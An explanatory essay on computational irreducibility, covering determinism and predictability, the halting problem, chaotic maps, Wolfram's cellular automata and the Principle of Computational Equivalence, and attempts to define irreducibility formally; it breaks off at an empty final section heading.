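# Computational irreducibility: how a deterministic system can be unpredictable from inside

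## Determinism, predictability and the difference between them

A process is computationally irreducible if nothing can work out its outcome with substantially less computation than the process itself performs. To learn its state after a million steps, one has to compute about a million steps, or wait and look. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea in the 1980s while studying cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Physicists and philosophers have since taken it up because it suggests how a world could follow strict laws while nobody inside it could work out what happens next. Some of them think it bears on free will. The idea makes sense only if one distinguishes determinism from predictability, and people have confused the two for about two centuries.

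### Laws, states and Laplace's intelligence

A world is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with its laws, fixes its state at every later time. The philosopher Robert Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, calls the core of this idea "unique evolution" and compares a deterministic system to a film, which shows the same sequence every time it is started from the same frame.

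The state must be complete because the state of a limited region may not fix what happens there later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Mary, who looks up on a clear night, notices a bright blue star and decides to stay outside a little longer. A month earlier, that starlight had not yet entered the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that time did not fix what she would do. Only the state of everything within a light-month of her could fix it.

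Whether the actual world is deterministic remains open. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, chance enters when somebody makes a measurement, but in 1952 the physicist David Bohm found a version that gives the same predictions with particles on fully determined paths. Even Newton's laws do not always determine what happens next. The philosopher John Norton described a dome shaped so that a ball at rest on its top may start to slide at any moment, in any direction, without breaking those laws. The puzzle about prediction does not depend on settling whether the world is deterministic, because it concerns deterministic systems, and there are plenty of those on paper and in computers.

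To predict a future state, a person or device must obtain a correct description of it before it occurs, which takes data, memory, a method and time. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a predictor with all of these. It was an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant (it needs the velocities too), and can analyse all this information. For it, Laplace wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers call it Laplace's demon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laplace probably had God in mind. That reading fits, because the intelligence is outside the world it describes. It has its data without measuring anything, and its calculation uses none of the world's matter or time.

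An embedded predictor, which is part of the system whose future it tries to compute, has none of these exemptions. It learns about the world through instruments and stores what it learns in some of the world's own matter, and the world keeps changing while it calculates. Mary's star is already a problem for it. To be certain what she will do a month from now, the predictor needs data from up to a light-month away, and the most distant data take the whole month to arrive.

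A world may be deterministic and still be unpredictable to every predictor inside it. *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, by the physicist Mark Hadley, describes a clockwork fairground figure that pours a cup of tea when somebody inserts a coin, then either drinks it or leaves it on the table. A lever in a sealed box determines which, and cogs move the lever. If one cog flips the lever at every coin and another flips it at every seventh, an onlooker already struggles to predict the outcome. Ten cogs with ten gear ratios each give the box ten billion internal states. An engineer who has the plans and can see the cogs can predict what happens to every cup, while the onlooker may as well guess.

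A process can also be predictable without being deterministic. If the decay of a radium atom is pure chance, nobody can predict when a given atom will decay, but anyone can predict very closely what fraction of a visible lump will be left after a century.

Some philosophers, including Karl Popper in 1982, have nonetheless defined determinism as predictability. John Earman's *Primer on Determinism* (1986) called an "epistemological sense" of determinism an abuse of language, since there was already a perfectly good word for it, namely prediction (a reader quotes the passage on Leiter Reports' *Quantum physics, free will, and determinism*). Earman's usage is better, because defining determinism as predictability leaves no way to say that Hadley's figure is deterministic and the onlooker cannot predict it.

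### Turing machines and the halting problem

The figure puzzles only people who cannot see inside it. Finding limits on prediction that remain when everything is visible requires an exact account of what a predictor can calculate. The standard account is the Turing machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that stands over one cell at a time. At each moment the machine is in one of finitely many internal states. A finite table gives, for every combination of state and symbol, what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state comes next. For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the last digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and halts. It turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

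Because a Turing machine's table is finite, one can write it as a string of symbols on the tape of another machine. There are therefore universal Turing machines, which take the number of any Turing machine and an input, and produce what that machine would produce from that input (Zwirn and Delahaye, *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, 2011). A universal machine is in effect a general-purpose computer, and the machines it imitates are its programs. Under the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone in the field accepts, a Turing machine can compute any function that some reasonable model of computation can compute.

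Some systems that look nothing like a computer are universal. In *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*, Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak (2018) point to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under four simple rules. Some of its patterns, made of hundreds of thousands of cells, behave like universal Turing machines. Wolfram went further in 1985 and proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. Copeland and colleagues regard this as an open empirical hypothesis against which nobody has yet found evidence.

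The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any program and input, whether the program will halt or run for ever. The answer can be hard to find even for a short program. Cristopher Moore's *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) mentions a machine that searches for counterexamples to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. Nobody knew then whether it would ever halt. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, a major achievement of modern mathematics published in 1995, established that it never does.

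No general method can determine whether any given program halts on a given input. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a procedure H always answers this question correctly. We can then write a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever. If H returns no, q halts. Now consider what happens when q runs on its own text. If q halts, H must have returned no, which means q does not halt. If q does not halt, H must have returned yes, which means q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

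Computer scientists therefore call the halting problem undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. This result applies to the whole class of questions. For any one program, either "print yes" or "print no" is a correct algorithm, though we may not know which. The result also applies only to questions with no time limit. Whether a machine will halt within a million steps is decidable, since one can run it for a million steps and see.

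It is not quite accurate to credit the theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, as textbooks usually do. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper and that Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that it is undecidable whether a program goes on printing digits forever and, from that, whether it ever prints a given symbol. The second question is equivalent to the halting problem. The self-referential proof above appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 book, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958.

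### Chaos, and a chaotic map with a shortcut

Long before anyone connected physics with the halting problem, physicists knew a simpler reason why deterministic systems can be unpredictable. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow rapidly, so imprecise knowledge of that state soon becomes useless for exact prediction. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the effect famous in 1963 with a simple model of convection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the usual criterion, exponential growth, in which an initial gap is multiplied by about e^(λt) after time t, for some positive number λ. It also corrects the common mistake of thinking that chaos refutes determinism. Each starting state still has only one future, even though a slightly different state has a different one.

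The doubling map shows this with simple arithmetic. It doubles a number x between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part: x → 2x mod 1. Starting from 0.1, the sequence runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and then repeats from 0.2. A second sequence starting at 0.1000000001 has an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰, which doubles at every step. After 20 steps the error is still only about 0.0001, and the two sequences are at 0.6 and 0.6001. After 32 steps they are at 0.6 and about 0.03. By step 33 the error has grown by a factor of 2³³, about 8.6 billion, to 0.86. That is nearly the width of the whole interval, so the first measurement now gives no information about where x is.

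*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) explains the reason in binary. Doubling a binary number moves the point one place to the right, and discarding the whole part deletes the digit that crossed it. So 0.11010… becomes 0.1010…, then 0.010…, and each step uses up one digit of the starting value. Someone who knows 33 binary digits, or about ten decimal ones, can predict 33 steps, and needs to measure ten more decimal places to predict another 33. An ordinary computer that stores 0.1 in standard double precision and repeats these steps reaches exactly 0 after 55 of them and stays there, because it has used up the stored digits. *Algorithmic Chaos* uses the theory of incompressible sequences to show that, if the starting point is random, an observer who sees only whether each value lies in the left or right half of the interval can guess the next half no better than a coin toss.

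Yet the map is easy to compute. Doubling n times is the same as multiplying once by 2ⁿ, so the state after n steps is 2ⁿ·x₀ mod 1, where x₀ is the starting value. If x₀ = 0.1, the state after a million steps depends only on the last digit of 2 to the power of a million. The last digits of the powers of two repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and a million is a multiple of four, so the last digit is 6 and the state is 0.6. If x₀ is another fraction p/q, the state depends on the remainder when 2ⁿ·p is divided by q. For a million steps, repeated squaring that keeps only remainders finds this in about 25 multiplications, whereas running the map takes a million doublings. This is a shortcut in the sense relevant to irreducibility, because it gives the state after n steps with substantially less computation than running the n steps.

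The factor 2ⁿ ruins the forecast when the data are approximate, but it also provides the shortcut when they are exact. Moore makes the same observation about the horseshoe map, a stretching and folding of the plane that occurs within many chaotic systems in physics. Predicting further ahead requires more digits, but the computation is trivial because the predictor finds a digit t steps from now by looking up the digit t places further along. Moore calls such a system chaotic but not complex.

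The doubling map shows that chaos by itself is not evidence of irreducibility. Still, very few chaotic systems have formulas that give a later state directly, according to *Autonomous choices among deterministic evolution-laws as source of uncertainty* (2016). The best-known example is x → 4x(1 − x), which Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann used in 1947 to imitate random numbers. A change of variable turns it into the doubling map, and its state after n steps is sin²(2ⁿ·arcsin √x₀).

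### Imprecise data, undecidable questions and lack of time

Chaos limits prediction when the data are imperfect, but undecidability can arise in a physical system even when the data are perfect. Moore's 1990 paper was the first to show how simple such a system can be. It describes a single particle bouncing among a finite number of curved mirrors. The digits of the particle's position encode the tape of a Turing machine, and the mirrors stretch, squeeze and redirect its path so that each passage carries out one step of the computation. The particle enters a certain region only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether it will, even when the coordinates are exact fractions. Nearby paths in such systems typically separate more slowly than in ordinary chaos, so the systems are less chaotic than the doubling map, but they are much harder to predict.

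How much this matters for real objects is in dispute. The mirrors have to act on infinitely many digits, and Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) reports the objection that nothing in a laboratory has infinitely many of anything. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, called such results very profound but without implications for humans. Moore replied that it is "sort of solipsistic" to dismiss infinite problems because life is finite, and others note that forecasters treat the ocean as a continuous fluid. A mathematical result also supports the sceptics. In *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (2012), Braverman, Grigo and Rojas proved that even a little random noise destroys a system's ability to simulate a Turing machine and makes its long-run statistics computable, although noise also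 makes short-term prediction harder.

A deterministic machine with a finite memory has a finite number of possible states. If it runs for more steps than that without halting, it must have returned to an earlier state, and from there it repeats itself forever. So one can always decide whether it halts by running it for as many steps as it has states. But a memory of just 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰ states, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros, and no computer will ever work through that many steps. Whether such a machine halts is therefore decidable, but the answer remains out of reach unless somebody finds a quicker way to get it. This is the obstacle that irreducibility is about.

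Zwirn and Delahaye treat computational irreducibility as a separate kind of unpredictability, one that concerns computing time. For them, predicting a computation means finding its result faster than the computation does. Using a faster computer does not count, since the original process could run on it too. The prediction must use a method that needs fewer steps, and Wolfram conjectured that in most cases there is none. Even with perfect data and a program that computes tomorrow's exact weather, a forecaster has no forecast if the program takes two days to run.

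Exact data would remove the difficulty caused by chaos, but it would not help with an undecidable question or a process that has no shortcut. Unlimited time would help only with the missing shortcut, and the answer would come after the event. A single system, perhaps the weather, can present several of these difficulties at once, which is one reason writers confuse them. Moore himself proves that his particle's fate is undecidable, then adds that one can do no better than simulate it and see, and calls this Wolfram's computational irreducibility. But a question about the particle's entire infinite future can have no general answer even if its state at step one million is quick to compute, so showing that the computation is slow requires a separate argument.

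### What determinism seems to take away

People care about determinism largely because it appears to threaten free will. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Neither view settles whether our world is deterministic, so an incompatibilist may conclude either that nobody has free will or that determinism is false.

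The main argument for incompatibilism is the consequence argument, which Bishop states informally. If determinism is true, a person's acts are consequences of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before she was born is up to her, so their consequences, including her present acts, are not up to her either.

The argument assumes that an agent acted freely only if she had what philosophers call the ability to do otherwise. Incompatibilists take this to mean that a different act was possible with the past and the laws exactly as they were, which determinism rules out. Many compatibilists take it to mean that she would have acted differently if she had wanted to, which determinism allows. Others question the premise about the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the deterministic theories physicists use work in both directions,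 so the present state fixes the past as much as the past fixes the present. Carl Hoefer, Jenann Ismael and Barry Loewer defend compatibilism on this basis, arguing that physics gives the past no special power over what people do.

Another tradition holds that a person acts freely when she is the source of her act, whatever alternatives she had. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a room with a person he longs to see, and then locked in. He wakes, is delighted and stays. He could not have left, but staying is his own doing. Incompatibilists worry about this account too, because in a deterministic world every source has an earlier source. The Stanford entry gives the example of Ted, who goes to the fridge for a beer because the match is on and he is a bit thirsty. On this description, the causes of his act look like his own reasons for it. But once we add that the state of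 the world in 1900, together with the laws of nature, already entailed that he would get the beer, Ted begins to look like a bystander.

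## Wolfram's idea: processes with no shortcut

Wolfram's idea began with a question about physics, not free will. He wanted to know why some processes, such as the orbit of a single planet, have neat formulas, while others can only be worked out by lengthy calculation. In the historical notes to his 2002 book, online as Wolfram Science's *The Principle of Computational Equivalence*, he quotes a 1684 remark of Newton's about planets that all attract one another. Newton thought that describing their motions by exact laws that allow easy calculation would exceed "the force of any human mind". In the 1950s and 1960s people often discussed whether computer calculations could ever run faster than the actual weather. Most people saw such difficulties as practical obstacles that a cleverer formula or a better approximation would remove. Wolfram came to think that often nothing would remove them,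 and by his own account he had formulated the concept of computational irreducibility by 1984.

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, started from the fact that computers are physical systems. A physical process turns a starting state into a later one by following laws, so one can regard it as a computation. A theorist with a shortcut predicts the outcome before the process reaches it by using a more sophisticated computation than the process performs. But the theorist's calculation also has to run on a physical device. If the process can already do everything a computer can do, no device can perform a more sophisticated computation, and the only ways to learn the outcome are to simulate the process or to watch it.

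Researchers had by then worked out how to make universal computers from electric circuits, colliding spheres and networks of chemical reactions. Wolfram called these constructions "arcane" and admitted that hard problems would be rare if they occurred only in them. He argued that such problems are common, and his main examples were cellular automata.

### Elementary cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, infinite in both directions, each black (1) or white (0). At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own current colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a result to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers the rules by reading the eight results as a binary number. He explains in Pioneer Works' *Picture This* that the results 00011110 make 30, so he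 calls that rule "rule 30".

The table gives the relevant rules. Each column heading shows the old colours of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, in that order.

| Old colours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

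### A rule with a formula and a rule without one

Under rule 90 a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours is black. In symbols, new cell = left XOR right, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If row 0 is a single black cell, the next five rows are 101, 10001, 1010101, 100000001 and 10100000101.

This is Pascal's triangle with odd numbers coloured black and even numbers white. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, and a sum is odd exactly when one of the two is odd and the other even. Rule 90 likewise makes a cell black exactly when one of its two neighbours in the row above is black and the other white. If we number every other cell of row n from k = 0 at the left end to k = n at the right end, then cell k is black exactly when the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n − k)!) is odd. The cells in between are always white. For row 5 the coefficients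 are 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1, so the numbered cells are black, black, white, white, black and black. Putting the white cells back between them gives 10100000101.

The coefficients soon become enormous, but we can use a theorem of the French mathematician Édouard Lucas to find whether one is odd without calculating it. The coefficient is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k is in a place where n also has a 1. Five is 101 in binary, so for n = 5, k can be 000, 001, 100 or 101, which are the cells 0, 1, 4 and 5 found above. One million has 20 binary digits, seven of them 1s, so row one million has 2⁷ = 128 black cells among its 2,000,001. Finding the colour of any cell in that row takes 20 comparisons of digits, while running the automaton that far takes about a trillion cell updates. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram shows that some other cellular automata can do this kind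 of calculation. They start from the binary digits of a cell's position and find in 20 steps a colour that a nested pattern like rule 90's would take a million steps to produce.

Rule 30 has an equally short formula for one step: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 if either input is 1 or both are. From one black cell it produces these rows:

```
    1
   111
  11001
 1101111
110010001
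```

The middle cells, read downwards, are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Wolfram found no repetition in the first million cells of this column, and it passed every test of randomness he tried. His team has since computed a billion cells. Nobody knows a formula for the column like the binomial one, or can even prove that the column never repeats. Whether it ever repeats has been a prize question since 2019 and was still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's project page *Rule 30*.

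The difference comes from the OR. With XOR alone, one can follow each black cell's effect separately and combine the results at the end, because the effects add up or cancel out. OR prevents this because two black cells together have the same effect as one.

Even so, parts of rule 30's pattern are easy to predict. The last digit of each row is always 1, and the digit before it alternates between 0 and 1. Each digit further left equals the digit one row earlier in the same place, counted from the right-hand end, XORed with the OR of the two digits to its right in that earlier row. So when those two digits repeat with some period, the next one inwards repeats with the same period or twice that, and all the periods are powers of 2. The last four digits repeat every four rows, so row one million ends in 0001, as row 4 does. This shortcut fails in the middle, because the centre cell of row n is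 n places from the end and the periods grow with depth. According to the project page, the 54th diagonal from the right edge repeats only after 4,194,304 rows.

### The argument of *A New Kind of Science*

Nobody has found a formula for rule 30's centre column, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Chapter 12 of *A New Kind of Science* gives a general argument for expecting none, in rule 30 and in most systems that look like it. Many systems with very simple rules are universal, and according to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost every process that does not look simple is computationally as sophisticated as a universal machine. If so, a scientist's brain or computer is no more sophisticated than the process it tries to predict. Wolfram argues that a predictor can "outrun" a process only if it can perform more sophisticated computations than the process does, so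 the scientist's brain or computer has to go through almost as many steps as the process itself.

Unlike the unpredictability of chaos, this obstacle would remain even if the predictor knew the starting row exactly. Wolfram also extends the argument to science as a whole, inferring that almost no behaviour that seems complex to us can have an easy theory.

Its best-supported premise is that simple systems can be universal. Until the 1990s, researchers had proved universality only for elaborate cellular automata. Alvy Ray Smith built a universal one with 18 colours in 1970, and in 1989 Kristian Lindgren and Mats Nordahl got the number down to seven, which still required a rule with 343 cases. By 1985 Wolfram suspected that rule 110, which has only eight cases, was universal. In 1991 he asked a young assistant, Matthew Cook, to find out whether it was. Wolfram says that after a few months Cook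 became convinced nobody would ever prove it, and that he insisted Cook keep trying. Cook had the main elements of a proof in 1994. Corrections followed in 1998, and the proof appeared in a journal as Cook's *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* in 2004.

The proof shows that rule 110 can imitate a very simple kind of computer, the cyclic tag system, which in turn can imitate any Turing machine. A cyclic tag system consists of a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of words. At each step the machine deletes the first symbol of the string and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the current word from the list to the end. Then it moves on to the next word, returning to the top of the list after the last. Suppose the words are 11 and 0 and the string is 10. The string becomes 011, then 11, then 111. In rule 110, small patterns travel sideways across a regular background and change when they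 collide. Cook found starting rows in which the collisions carry out the deleting and adding.

### Hard inputs and typical inputs

A universal system can perform any computation with a suitable starting row, but this doesn't imply that it does anything difficult from an ordinary one. Wolfram acknowledges this, and adds that Cook's proof needs extremely complicated starting rows even for rather simple computations. The rows must also be infinite, with one repeating pattern extending to the left and a different one to the right. According to Esolang's *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether rule 110 is universal when it starts from a finite pattern.

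A universal machine often runs processes that do have shortcuts. A laptop can run the doubling map one step at a time for a million steps, but the formula gives the result sooner. Wolfram wrote in 1985 that a computer can find the outcome of its own evolution only by following it through. That is true at most of a method meant to work for every program, because many individual programs can easily be predicted faster than they run.

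The book gives a reason why no such general method exists. A universal system can emulate any other system, including any device built to predict it. A device that always outran the universal system would therefore have to outrun itself, so Wolfram concludes that nothing can systematically do so. This argument works only if the emulation is reasonably quick. In *Book Review*, a critical assessment of *A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2002) pointed out that the simulations Cook's proof relied on required exponential slowdown. At that rate, a million steps of rule 110 may accomplish only about 20 steps of a Turing machine's work, since 2²⁰ is about a million. A predictor that covered those million steps in 20 would be no faster than the Turing machine, so there would be no contradiction.

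Turlough Neary and Damien Woods repaired this in 2006 by cutting the slowdown from exponential to polynomial (a fixed power of the running time), according to Elementary CA Zoo's *Rule 110*. This excludes any shortcut for rule 110 that works from every starting row and is as drastic as rule 90's. Such a shortcut would shorten all long computations just as drastically, and computer scientists have known since 1965 that some cannot be shortened that much. The repaired argument does not exclude shortcuts that save less, or a drastic shortcut from one particular row, such as one with a single black cell.

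Universality may not be necessary for irreducibility either. In 1985 Wolfram allowed that chaotic-looking automata might have no shortcut even if they cannot carry out certain computations and so are not universal. This matters for rule 30, which nobody has proved universal. Wolfram discusses the worry that its behaviour may be too random for anyone to use it as a computer.

### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

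The Principle extends the argument from hard inputs to typical ones. In Wolfram's most general wording, almost all processes that are not obviously simple are "computations of equivalent sophistication". This combines three claims. The first is that nothing in nature computes anything that a universal machine cannot, which is close to the Church–Turing thesis. The second is that most systems that do not look simple reach this upper limit. The third is that they reach it in their ordinary behaviour, from simple starting states, without a specially prepared input. The third claim would make rule 30 irreducible from a single black cell, and Wolfram strongly suspects that essentially every possible computation occurs somewhere in that pattern.

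Wolfram's evidence is mostly pictures. They repeatedly show simple rules producing complicated patterns from simple starting conditions, and more complicated starting conditions typically do not make the patterns look any different. The pattern grown from one black cell often contains blocks that match essentially all possible starting rows, so whatever the rule can do from any of those rows also happens somewhere inside that pattern. The pictures cannot show whether the complicated patterns are also hard to compute.

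An example in *A New Kind of Science* shows that a process can look complex and still have a shortcut. When the powers of 2 are written in decimal, one under another, they form a cellular automaton with ten colours, because each digit depends only on the digit above it and on whether the digit to the right of that one is 5 or more, which produces a carry. The pattern looks complex, but row 10 can be computed without ten doublings. Ten is 1010 in binary. Starting from 1, one squares once for each binary digit, and doubles after the squaring if the digit is 1, which gives 2, 4, 32 and 1024. Wolfram estimates that computing row n this way takes about n(log n)³ operations, compared with about n² for running the automaton. He suspects that complex-looking systems with such shortcuts are very rare, but he gives no way of counting them.

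The example also weakens the last step of his argument, from equal sophistication to equal work. A computer that does the squaring is no more sophisticated than a universal machine, but it finishes sooner because it uses a better method. Universality concerns what a system can compute given enough time, and two universal systems may take very different times over the same task. So even if the Principle is true, the argument for irreducibility needs a further premise about speed. Wolfram does address one trivial way to gain speed, which is to write a rule that performs several steps at once. This is always possible, but he replies that the rule becomes more complicated and may save nothing. A rule that performs ten steps of rule 30 at once, for instance, would depend on 21 cells and need a table of 2²¹ entries, about two million. His reply doesn't address better methods such as squaring.

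### Critics and replies

Aaronson thought the Principle was less new than Wolfram did, because it expressed the conventional wisdom of theoretical computer science, where people already expected universality to be widespread. He also objected to how much Wolfram concluded from very small universal machines. All of those known when Aaronson wrote need their input in an extremely complicated encoding, so the complexity may have moved from the program into the encoding. Aaronson proposed testing whether an extremely short program can solve a problem of real interest, such as multiplying matrices, with its input written in a standard way. He wrote that Wolfram never came close to providing such a program.

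Others have objected that the Principle is too vague to test. Harry Foundalis, in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, accepts that it may be impossible to state formally, as with the Church–Turing thesis, but still judges it void of content. Joost Joosten (2012), in *On the necessity of complexity*, is more sympathetic and proposes another principle that would explain it, though he too remarks that "almost all" is vague. Joosten also describes the theoretical obstacle. If Wolfram is right, there is almost nothing between obviously simple processes and universal ones. Yet theorists have proved that some solvable problems take exponentially growing time while others do not, and they know a rich structure of "intermediate degrees". These are the degrees of undecidable problems that are easier than the halting problem, meaning that a device that could answer them would not be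 enough to solve the halting problem.

Wolfram had already addressed the point about intermediate degrees in 2002. He argued that the known examples all have very intricate rules, and that they fail to be universal only in the narrow part of their behaviour that their inventors count as output, while almost everything else they do is universal. This is a fair description of artificial examples, but it does not answer Joosten's remark about running times.

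Wolfram suspected, based on the Principle, that a certain Turing machine with two states and three colours was universal, and in 2007 he offered a prize for a proof or a refutation. Somebody soon won it with a proof. In *Living a Paradigm Shift* (2012), a reply to his reviewers, Wolfram cites the result as a verified prediction and says that, as far as he knows, no review raised a relevant factual issue that the book had not already addressed in some way. The proof does support the claim that universality is common among simple systems. Like Cook's, though, it concerns what a machine can do with a suitable tape, so it is weak evidence about typical behaviour.

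Other parts of his defence make the Principle harder to refute. Wolfram expects almost any version that mathematicians could readily investigate by proof to be "largely irrelevant" to the true Principle. The Principle also covers only "almost all" processes, so a single counterexample cannot refute it. He admits that rules in the real world may not be typical. Engineers choose rules with predictable behaviour, and natural selection seems to do something similar. He calls it "my guess" that the rules in the rest of nature are in no way specially chosen. Looking back on the book after 15 years, he wrote that the Principle "might not be true" and conceded that rule 30 might correspond to a fundamentally simpler computation than a hurricane.

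He has since looked for stronger evidence in exhaustive search, which does give proofs, though only for tiny machines. In January 2026, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram examined all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two colours. Of these, 2,017 halt on every input, and together they compute 189 different functions. For eight of the functions, every such machine that computes them needs at least about 2n² steps on inputs of n binary digits. Wolfram calls results like this proofs of restricted forms of irreducibility.

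In 2002 Aaronson doubted that this approach would extend even to five-state machines, because nobody then knew how long such a machine could run on a blank tape before halting. An online collaboration settled that question in 2024 with a computer-checked proof that the maximum is 47,176,870 steps. His other worry, that the number of machines grows exponentially with the number of states, remains. A larger machine may also be faster. For one of Wolfram's eight functions, the only two-state machine takes 1 + 4n + 2n² steps, while six three-state machines take 1 + 2n + 2n². That gain is small, but searching small machines cannot rule out a large gain from bigger ones.

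## What has been defined and proved

Proving that rule 30 has no shortcut requires an exact definition of a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye found Wolfram's description too loose for this, starting with the word "faster", and devoted most of their 2011 paper to trying to repair it.

### When one method is faster than another

For any single result, there is a very fast program that just prints it. Someone who has already run rule 30 for a million steps, for example, can write a program that immediately prints the colour of the millionth centre cell. A shortcut therefore has to be a single program that takes n as input and is right for every n, and the test is how its running time grows with n.

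A constant-factor speed-up cannot count as a shortcut. Enlarging a Turing machine's alphabet speeds it up, because each new symbol can stand for a block of old ones and each step can do the work of several. According to the linear speed-up theorem, if a machine takes f(n) steps on inputs of length n, then for any fraction ε, another machine can do the same computation in εf(n) + n steps. If halving the number of steps were enough for a shortcut, nearly every long computation would have one. Computer scientists therefore compare orders of growth. A running time "of order n²" stays between two constant multiples of n² once n is large.

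The order of growth depends on the machine. To check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a one-tape Turing machine needs order n² steps, because its head has to keep travelling between the two ends. A two-tape machine needs only order n. Zwirn and Delahaye's one-tape machine for producing the first n rows of an elementary cellular automaton takes order n³ steps, and their two-tape machine takes order n². A one-tape machine can simulate any multi-tape machine in about the square of its time, so extra tapes can never save more than that. *Life Without Death is P-complete*, by David Griffeath and Cristopher Moore, points out that a parallel computer with a processor for every cell needs only about n steps. The automaton itself also takes n steps, because it updates all its cells at once. A claim that nothing is faster than rule 30 therefore means little unless it specifies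 which machines it covers.

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some specially constructed problems have no fastest program, because every program for them is much slower than some other program. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013), Zwirn excludes such problems and assumes that natural ones have a fastest program.

### Jobs that no method can do much faster

Some computations provably cannot be sped up drastically. By the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, machines with somewhat more time can solve problems that no machine with less time can. Multiplying the allowed time by any factor that grows faster than log n is enough. For example, some yes-or-no questions can be answered in order n² log² n steps but not in order n² steps.

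The proof is the halting argument with a clock added. Let D be a program that receives the text of another program p, which is n symbols long. D runs p on p's own text for n² log n steps. If p has answered yes or no by then, D gives the opposite answer. Running another program and keeping count costs D a further factor of about log n, so D takes order n² log² n steps. Suppose that a program q did the same job as D in only order n² steps. When D receives the text of q, it has time to run q to the end, and then it gives the opposite of q's answer. So q does not do D's job after all. (If q's text is too short for the clock to allow this, one can pad it with useless instructions.)

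Zwirn and Delahaye conclude from the theorem that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of order log² n. This makes precise Wolfram's argument that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. The physicist Seth Lloyd has applied the same theorem to agents who try to predict their own decisions.

The theorem is unconditional, but it concerns programs such as D, which must handle every possible program and is built to give a different answer from competing programs. It leaves open whether a particular process started from a particular state, such as rule 30 started from one black cell, has a shortcut.

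### Definitions that fail

To define irreducibility, Zwirn and Delahaye first sorted the elementary automata by the time needed to produce all the rows up to row n and the time needed to produce row n directly. Rules 90 and 158 take order n² steps to simulate, but a program can write their row n in order n steps, the fastest possible order for a row of 2n + 1 cells. Under rule 2, a single black cell moves sideways, so simulation takes only order n steps, and Zwirn and Delahaye did not want to call anything so simple irreducible. That leaves rules such as 30 and 110, which take order n² steps to simulate and have no known direct method.

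Algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, cannot separate irreducible automata from predictable ones. One idea was to call an automaton irreducible if row n were always more complex than the number n by some margin, so that one could in a sense read from each row how many steps had passed. But one can also read this from a block of black cells that grows by one cell on each side at every step, which is easy to predict. A short program containing the rule and the number n can print row n of any elementary automaton, so Rule 30's rows are hardly more complex than those of the growing block.

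Charles Bennett's logical depth seems better suited, because it measures time. The depth of a string is the time its shortest program takes to print it. A random string is shallow, since its shortest program copies it out, and a string of zeros is shallow too. A deep string has a short description but takes a long time to produce from it. Zwirn and Delahaye first considered requiring each row to be deeper than the one before. Because an irreducible automaton might occasionally produce a simple row, they then considered requiring only that the depth keep reaching order n².

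Logical depth fails as a definition of irreducibility for processes with short outputs. The nth cell of rule 30's centre column is a single digit, and "print 1" is a short program that finishes immediately. Depth also allows a different shortest program for every row, whereas irreducibility concerns whether one program can produce them all.

The obvious remaining definition is that no program computes row n, for every n, in fewer than order n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye rejected it as incomplete. They wanted the definition to require that any computation of the outcome pass through the process's intermediate states, or something close to them. Marius Krumm and Markus Müller later built an account of agency on a similar idea.

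### The final definition and its theorem

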